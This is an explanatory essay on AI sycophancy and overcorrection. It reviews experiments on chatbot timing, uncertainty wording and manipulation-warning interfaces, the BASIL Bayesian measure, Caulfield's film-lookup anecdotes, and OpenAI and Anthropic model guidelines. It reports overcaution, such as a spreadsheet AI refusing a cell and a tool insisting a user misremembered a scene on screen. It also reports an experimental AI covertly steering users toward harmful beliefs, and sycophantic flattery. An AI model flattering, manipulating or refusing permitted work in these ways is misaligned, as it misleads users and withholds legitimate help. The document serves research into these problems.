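Deciding on an answer before asking may do little to protect users from an agreeable assistant. The user in the office quarrel had made up their mind before typing anything. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants always answered before they heard an adviser, and those who got no feedback still trusted the advisers who agreed with them. Committing to an answer could even make the assistant more sycophantic if it sees that commitment, since Dubois and colleagues found that firm convictions drew more sycophancy than plain statements. Committing first should work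 best when users write their answer somewhere the assistant can't read it.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied when people should turn to an AI. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council that had to accept or reject a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Half the participants had 10 minutes, which felt rushed, and half had 30.

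The researchers measured myside bias as the difference between the numbers of valid arguments for and against the offer. These are the averages for people who had 30 minutes.

| Access to the chatbot | Valid arguments | Myside bias | Documents recalled | Reliability of documents judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 4.56 | 3.79 | 2.23 | 38% |
| Throughout | 4.42 | 3.34 | 2.03 | 34% |
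| Last third | 5.25 | 3.42 | 2.56 | 39% |
| None | 5.12 | 4.41 | 2.99 | 44% |

People with late access showed significantly less myside bias than people with no chatbot, and made about as many arguments. We can work out what this meant for a typical essay. The arguments on the two sides add up to the total, and the bias score is the difference between them, so

arguments on the weaker side = (total − bias) / 2

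This gives (5.25 − 3.42) / 2, or about 0.9, with late access and about 0.4 without the chatbot. Late access added about one opposing argument for every two essays, on average. Much of the change came from eight of the 48 people, who had argued only against the offer and then added an average of 2.2 arguments for it that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

Continuous access also lowered the bias score, but people in that group made fewer arguments, so they may have had less to say rather than a more balanced view. They were also significantly worse than people with no chatbot at judging which documents were reliable, which means they were less vigilant towards sources other than the AI.

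Late access to the chatbot had no effect on the overall essay score, which was 5.77 with late access and 5.76 with no chatbot. More balanced essays don't necessarily mean better decisions, since the task had no single right answer. The benefit also disappeared when people had only 10 minutes. Those with late access then scored 1.86 for their essays, compared with 3.80 for those who had the chatbot at the start.

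The benefit probably depended on both what the chatbot said and when people used it. One participant wrote the essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer and received arguments on both sides. Nearly a third of those with late access and enough time used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance. If it had only praised their essays, late access might have made them more confident in a one-sided argument.

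People's own reports are a poor measure of whether an assistant makes them think critically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, asked people whether questions in the interface had encouraged them to think critically. But in Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely depended on when they could use the chatbot, although the timing clearly affected their essays and what they remembered.

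### Stating uncertainty and giving sources

When an assistant states its uncertainty about a point, users can judge how competent it is on that point. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with medical questions and an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

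*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who could check a chatbot's answers. People who trusted the chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Anything that lowers trust in all its answers will therefore improve accuracy when it is wrong and reduce accuracy when it is right, so the overall effect will depend on how often it is wrong. Uncertain wording can help reliably only if the chatbot uses it more often when it is wrong.

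Sources let people check a claim, but people may take the presence of sources as a reason not to check. In one experiment, people were more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with sources or an explanation. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

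Studies of these features are hard to compare because they measure different things. A table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists some that asked people how much they relied on the AI, some that recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, and others that measured the accuracy of people's beliefs or what they intended to share. A feature could improve how much people say they rely on the AI without affecting the other measures.

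When an assistant agrees with a user, the most useful uncertainty for it to express may be about what it hasn't heard. No source could show what the colleague intended, and even a page of real references on workplace credit-stealing would be selective evidence. But the assistant could say that it has only the user's account and doesn't know who asked for the slides. This would tell the user what to find out, though the experiments on uncertain wording didn't test statements like this.

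### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

Warning labels may have done so little partly because a permanent banner doesn't show users which reply to doubt. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that flags individual replies. After the AI's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply shows the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps count across the conversation.

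In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI that secretly pushed a harmful belief. For example, when someone asked about managing money, the AI steered them towards risky decisions. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People with the interface also rated the AI as less ethical and less reliable, and its advice as more biased.

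The interface therefore lowered trust and protected people's beliefs, but there is less evidence that it made them check. Of the messages from people who had the interface, only 1.1% asked the AI for sources or proof, 28% argued with the substance of what it said, and about 40% showed no resistance. Smith and colleagues analysed only this group's messages, so we can't tell whether the interface made people argue more. People's confidence in their answers also rose by about the same amount with or without it.

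The results show what accurate warnings could do, but they don't show that anyone can produce such warnings. The interface could identify the AI's tactics because the AI recorded them before writing each reply. When the researchers used a language model to detect the tactics from the text alone, its judgements hardly matched those of human raters, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other.

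Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a separate model to detect manipulation in an experiment where 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI. The AI sometimes flattered them or steered them towards particular products. Warnings that appeared at that moment reduced the share of its slanted recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand had no significant effect. When people had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0% of the slanted recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from having no warning.

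Yet the successful warnings didn't make people better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they said they were. Sycophancy was especially hard to notice. People flagged only 4% of sycophantic replies, and they followed a sycophantic AI's recommendation 77% of the time, more than with any other tactic.

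Both experiments measured protection from bad advice. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, everyone talked to a manipulative AI, so a user who rejected everything it said would have looked perfectly protected. To find out whether such warnings help people tell good advice from bad, researchers would also need to give some participants an honest assistant and an interface that occasionally gives a false warning.

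## How should an assistant agree when the user is right?

An assistant that objected to everything would avoid sycophancy, but its objections would be as uninformative as automatic agreement. Being harsher with everyone doesn't help much either, because people are often right.

Suppose 100 users each bring a claim to an assistant, and 80 of them are right. The table compares two hypothetical assistants. Each is three times as likely to agree with a user who is right as with one who is wrong.

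| | Milder assistant | Harsher assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are right | 72 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of its agreements that are correct | 92% | 92% |
| Share of its objections that are correct | 64% | 33% |

The harsher assistant endorses two fewer mistakes but objects to 24 more people who are right. Its agreement is no better evidence that a user is right, and two thirds of its objections are mistaken, so users would have good reason to ignore them.

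### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. If a plumber thinks a pipe is about to burst, an assistant should take the possibility more seriously. Tests that count changed answers don't distinguish this from sycophancy, and tests that count wrong answers work only where researchers know the right ones. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's change of view with the change that its own probability estimates would justify.

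We can apply their method to the office quarrel. Let X be the claim that the colleague meant to take the credit, and E the fact that the user's name is missing from the slides. The researchers would ask the model how likely X is before it hears about the slides, and how likely a missing name would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in X that the model should have once it knows about the slides:

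P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

If the model's three answers are 40%, 90% and 30%, this comes to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or 67%.

Atwell and colleagues would then ask for the model's actual confidence in three ways. One version gives nobody's opinion, another adds that an unnamed person believes X, and the last adds that the user does. Suppose the model answers 67%, 72% and 85%. The first five-point rise is a response to anybody's opinion, and the other 13 points arise only because the opinion is the user's. They treat those 13 points as sycophancy. They separately measure how far the final answer is from the one Bayes' rule gives, which is 18 points in this example.

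A sycophantic shift can reduce this error. A model that responds too weakly to evidence might give a probability of 50% without the user's opinion and 65% with it, which is closer to the correct 67% but for the wrong reason. Atwell and colleagues tested several models on how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether they were culturally acceptable. The sycophantic shifts they found significantly increased the error for most models that already reacted too strongly to evidence.

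The method is less reliable when the user knows more than an unnamed stranger does. Our user has worked with the colleague, so some of the 13 points might be reasonable. But the user's opinion may rest entirely on facts the assistant already has. In that case the opinion should add nothing, and even the first five points count the same evidence twice. The opinion is new evidence only if it reflects something the user hasn't said, such as having seen this colleague do the same to someone else.

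Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. If the model put the chance of an innocent colleague leaving the name off at 5% instead of 30%, it could estimate a 92% chance of theft and still be consistent. The assistant's remark that people seldom omit a co-author by accident encourages the user to make the same change, so a model could pass the consistency test and still mislead the user.

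Developers could use the same measure in training. In one method that Atwell and colleagues tried, the model learns to prefer the answer closest to what its own estimates imply, whereas ordinary preference training would favour the answer people liked. They report that their training methods significantly reduced both sycophancy and inconsistency.

### When the assistant corrects someone who is right

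In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Mike Caulfield gives several examples of overcorrection from building Arc, an AI tool that looks up scenes in films. While watching *Romancing the Stone*, Caulfield wanted to know who played a woman who beats up Danny DeVito's character at a street party. The tool, running an older Google model, insisted that Caulfield had probably misremembered the scene, though it was on the television at that moment.

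In another test, Caulfield described a scene from *Sinners* with two people in a car, where a boy plays a song and the driver loves it. The film has a better-known musical scene in a car with four people. The tool sometimes confused the two and added the extra passengers, even though the description had ruled them out. Caulfield also complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, regularly "corrects" the names of new AI models to those of older ones it recognizes.

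These anecdotes show that overcorrection happens, but not how often or whether efforts to reduce sycophancy cause it. In the *Sinners* case, Caulfield thinks the tool was combining scraps of text from the web, many of them about the more famous scene. If so, it contradicted a correct user because its information was poor, and it might have done so however its developers had trained it to handle disagreement.

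There is some evidence that reducing sycophancy has unwanted side effects. Removing the weights behind it made models less responsive to reliable corrections, and Claude Sonnet 5 moralised slightly more than its more sycophantic predecessor. But every model in FIGS would revise its answer when given good evidence, so current assistants don't seem to be generally stubborn.

### Taking users at their word

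Caulfield concludes more broadly that information tools often have to accept what users tell them. For example, a spreadsheet's AI might reject your forecast of next year's income because you earned half as much last year. When you explain that a contract is coming, it might reply that it can't see any contract, refuse to fill in the cell and send you to a Wikipedia page on human biases. You couldn't finish your budget until the AI accepted information that you have and it lacks.

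Caulfield argues that no rule could require an AI to correct users whenever they are wrong, because sometimes the AI is wrong instead, and it is often unclear who is right. People are also entitled to make their own mistakes. Caulfield still wants corrections in some cases, such as when someone mixes up two characters, has a mistaken idea about their health or finances, or believes a conspiracy theory. But a reply that builds on a false premise does most harm when the user takes it for the opinion of an independent adviser. Caulfield prefers to think of the reply as a "fancy search result", which is based on the premise of the search without endorsing it. On this view, designers and teachers should help people stop treating AI replies as opinions.

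Users can't easily tell whether the assistant has assessed their premise or merely accepted it, since the reply may read the same either way. Caulfield could check by looking at the television, but the user in the office quarrel has no such check and may feel just as certain. Teaching people to think differently about chatbots may not be enough, given how little warning labels changed people's views of their own conflicts.

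Caulfield's examples nevertheless suggest a workable rule: consider how the user would know. Someone describing the film on their screen is a witness, and someone expecting a contract has private information. The user in the office quarrel knows that the project was joint and may have seen the slides. But the user was away on the day, so they know of the manager's praise only second-hand, and they are guessing at the colleague's intention. The assistant can accept what the user says about the project and the slides without accepting that guess.

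An assistant can also say when its answer depends on a premise it has accepted. When filling in a cell in a budget spreadsheet, it could note that the budget works only if the contract arrives. The user can then carry on without mistaking the result for confirmation that the contract exists. Doing this with every premise would be tiresome, so it makes most sense when the premise is doubtful and a mistake would be serious, as with an accusation against a colleague.

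### What developers ask of their models

An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covered excessive agreement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, OpenAI wanted its models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The article predates GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, so OpenAI had this standard in writing before it released the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April.

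The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is more specific. By default, the model should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which OpenAI treats as lying by omission. This rule would count against an assistant that thought of an innocent explanation for the missing name and left it out. Another rule forbids selective emphasis only when the model is pursuing its own agenda, so it doesn't clearly cover an assistant that selects evidence to suit the user.

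The same document also guards against overcorrection. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, OpenAI wants a plain yes and marks a reply about "many differing perspectives" as a violation. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI accepts "Absolutely!" but rejects a lecture on the nation's history. It is more cautious about big personal decisions. When a user's feelings have changed, it rejects a reply saying "things are over" and prefers one that asks when the change began.

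OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not only their instructions. This could encourage sycophancy if a model concluded that a user really wanted support. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains the default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

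*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a case close to the office quarrel, in which a user might come to regret sending an angry email. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. It can raise the possibility of regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Our user could therefore still send the complaint after hearing the other explanations, which respects Caulfield's point that people may make their own mistakes.

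Under the Model Spec's new section on memory and context, as summarised in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and disclose its assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive. In the office quarrel, the assistant broke this rule when it described how the colleague had responded to the praise.

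Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as mainly rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. A passage from the constitution, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, bases the case for honesty partly on its place in human ethics and partly on Claude's position and influence in society. The second reason applies to agreement because a model that always takes the user's side misleads far more people than a friend with the same habit. Anthropic also uses the term "performative assertions" for statements made openly in a role such as devil's advocate. Claude could therefore present the colleague's side of the story without claiming to believe it.

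Neither company's models fully meet its standards. OpenAI acknowledges that its models fall short of the revised Spec. In findings that Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The written standards also leave hard cases unresolved. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do when its principles conflict. The office quarrel is such a case, because the user is partly right.

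### Two replies about the colleague

A sycophantic reply might read:

> Your suspicion is fair. People rarely leave a co-author's name off by accident, and your colleague could easily have waited until you were back. Instead they accepted the praise for work you did together. You have every right to take this to your manager.

A reply that agrees in part might read:

> You have good reason to be annoyed, because it was a joint project and your name should have been on the slides. It's fair to ask for a correction. I can't tell whether your colleague meant to take the credit, since I've only heard your account and don't know who asked for the presentation or what your colleague said about your part in it. I'd agree with you if they let your manager believe the work was all theirs, but if they had an hour's notice and mentioned you aloud, I'd put it down to haste. Could you ask someone who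 was there?

The second reply separates the missing name from the motive because the user's account supports a complaint about the missing name much better than an accusation about the motive. It also ties its agreement to a stated fact, so the user could see that the agreement no longer held if their contribution had been minor. With "your suspicion is fair", the user can't tell which facts the agreement depends on.

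The reply leaves out remarks about how people usually behave because the user can't easily check them. It does acknowledge the user's annoyance, since people tend to rate assistants lower for disagreeing with them, and an assistant can't help people who stop using it. This doesn't endorse the accusation, because being annoyed about the slides is reasonable whatever the colleague intended.

The assistant says what it hasn't heard, to explain why it doesn't fully agree, and what would change its view, to give the user something to investigate. It gives one possibility on each side, because listing only innocent explanations would amount to arguing for the colleague. Its final question directs the user to someone with independent knowledge.

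Researchers have tested some of these choices in other settings, but others rest on reasoning alone.

| Choice in the second reply | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreeing about the slides but not the motive | Reasoning only |
| Naming the fact that supports the agreement | Reasoning only |
| Leaving out one-sided generalisations | Indirect: one-sided facts made people surer of their political views |
| Acknowledging the user's annoyance | Indirect: a friendly style made no significant difference to how right people felt |
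| Saying what the assistant has not heard | Indirect: uncertain wording helped people with medical questions, but it concerned the answer, not missing testimony |
| Saying what would change its view | Reasoning only, though hearing both sides helped people in experiments on debate |
| Suggesting someone who was there | Reasoning only |

The second reply has a weakness of its own. An assistant could learn to tell everybody that it has heard only one side, and users would soon skip the sentence as they skip compliments. The caveat is informative only if the assistant drops it when the evidence is good enough. Suppose the user adds that two people at the meeting heard the manager ask who had done the work, and that the colleague answered, "Just me." The assistant should now agree plainly:

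> Yes. If that's what they said, your colleague took credit for work you did together, and you'd be right to raise it.

The assistant's agreement still depends on the user's report, but one short "if" is enough to show this. Repeating that the motive was unclear would be overcorrection. Researchers could test for both sycophancy and overcorrection by giving an assistant two versions of this story, one in which the colleague answers "Just me" and one in which the colleague names the user. The user would make the same accusation with the same confidence in both. A sycophantic assistant would accept it both times, an overcorrecting one would doubt it both times, and a good one would change its answer to fit the facts.
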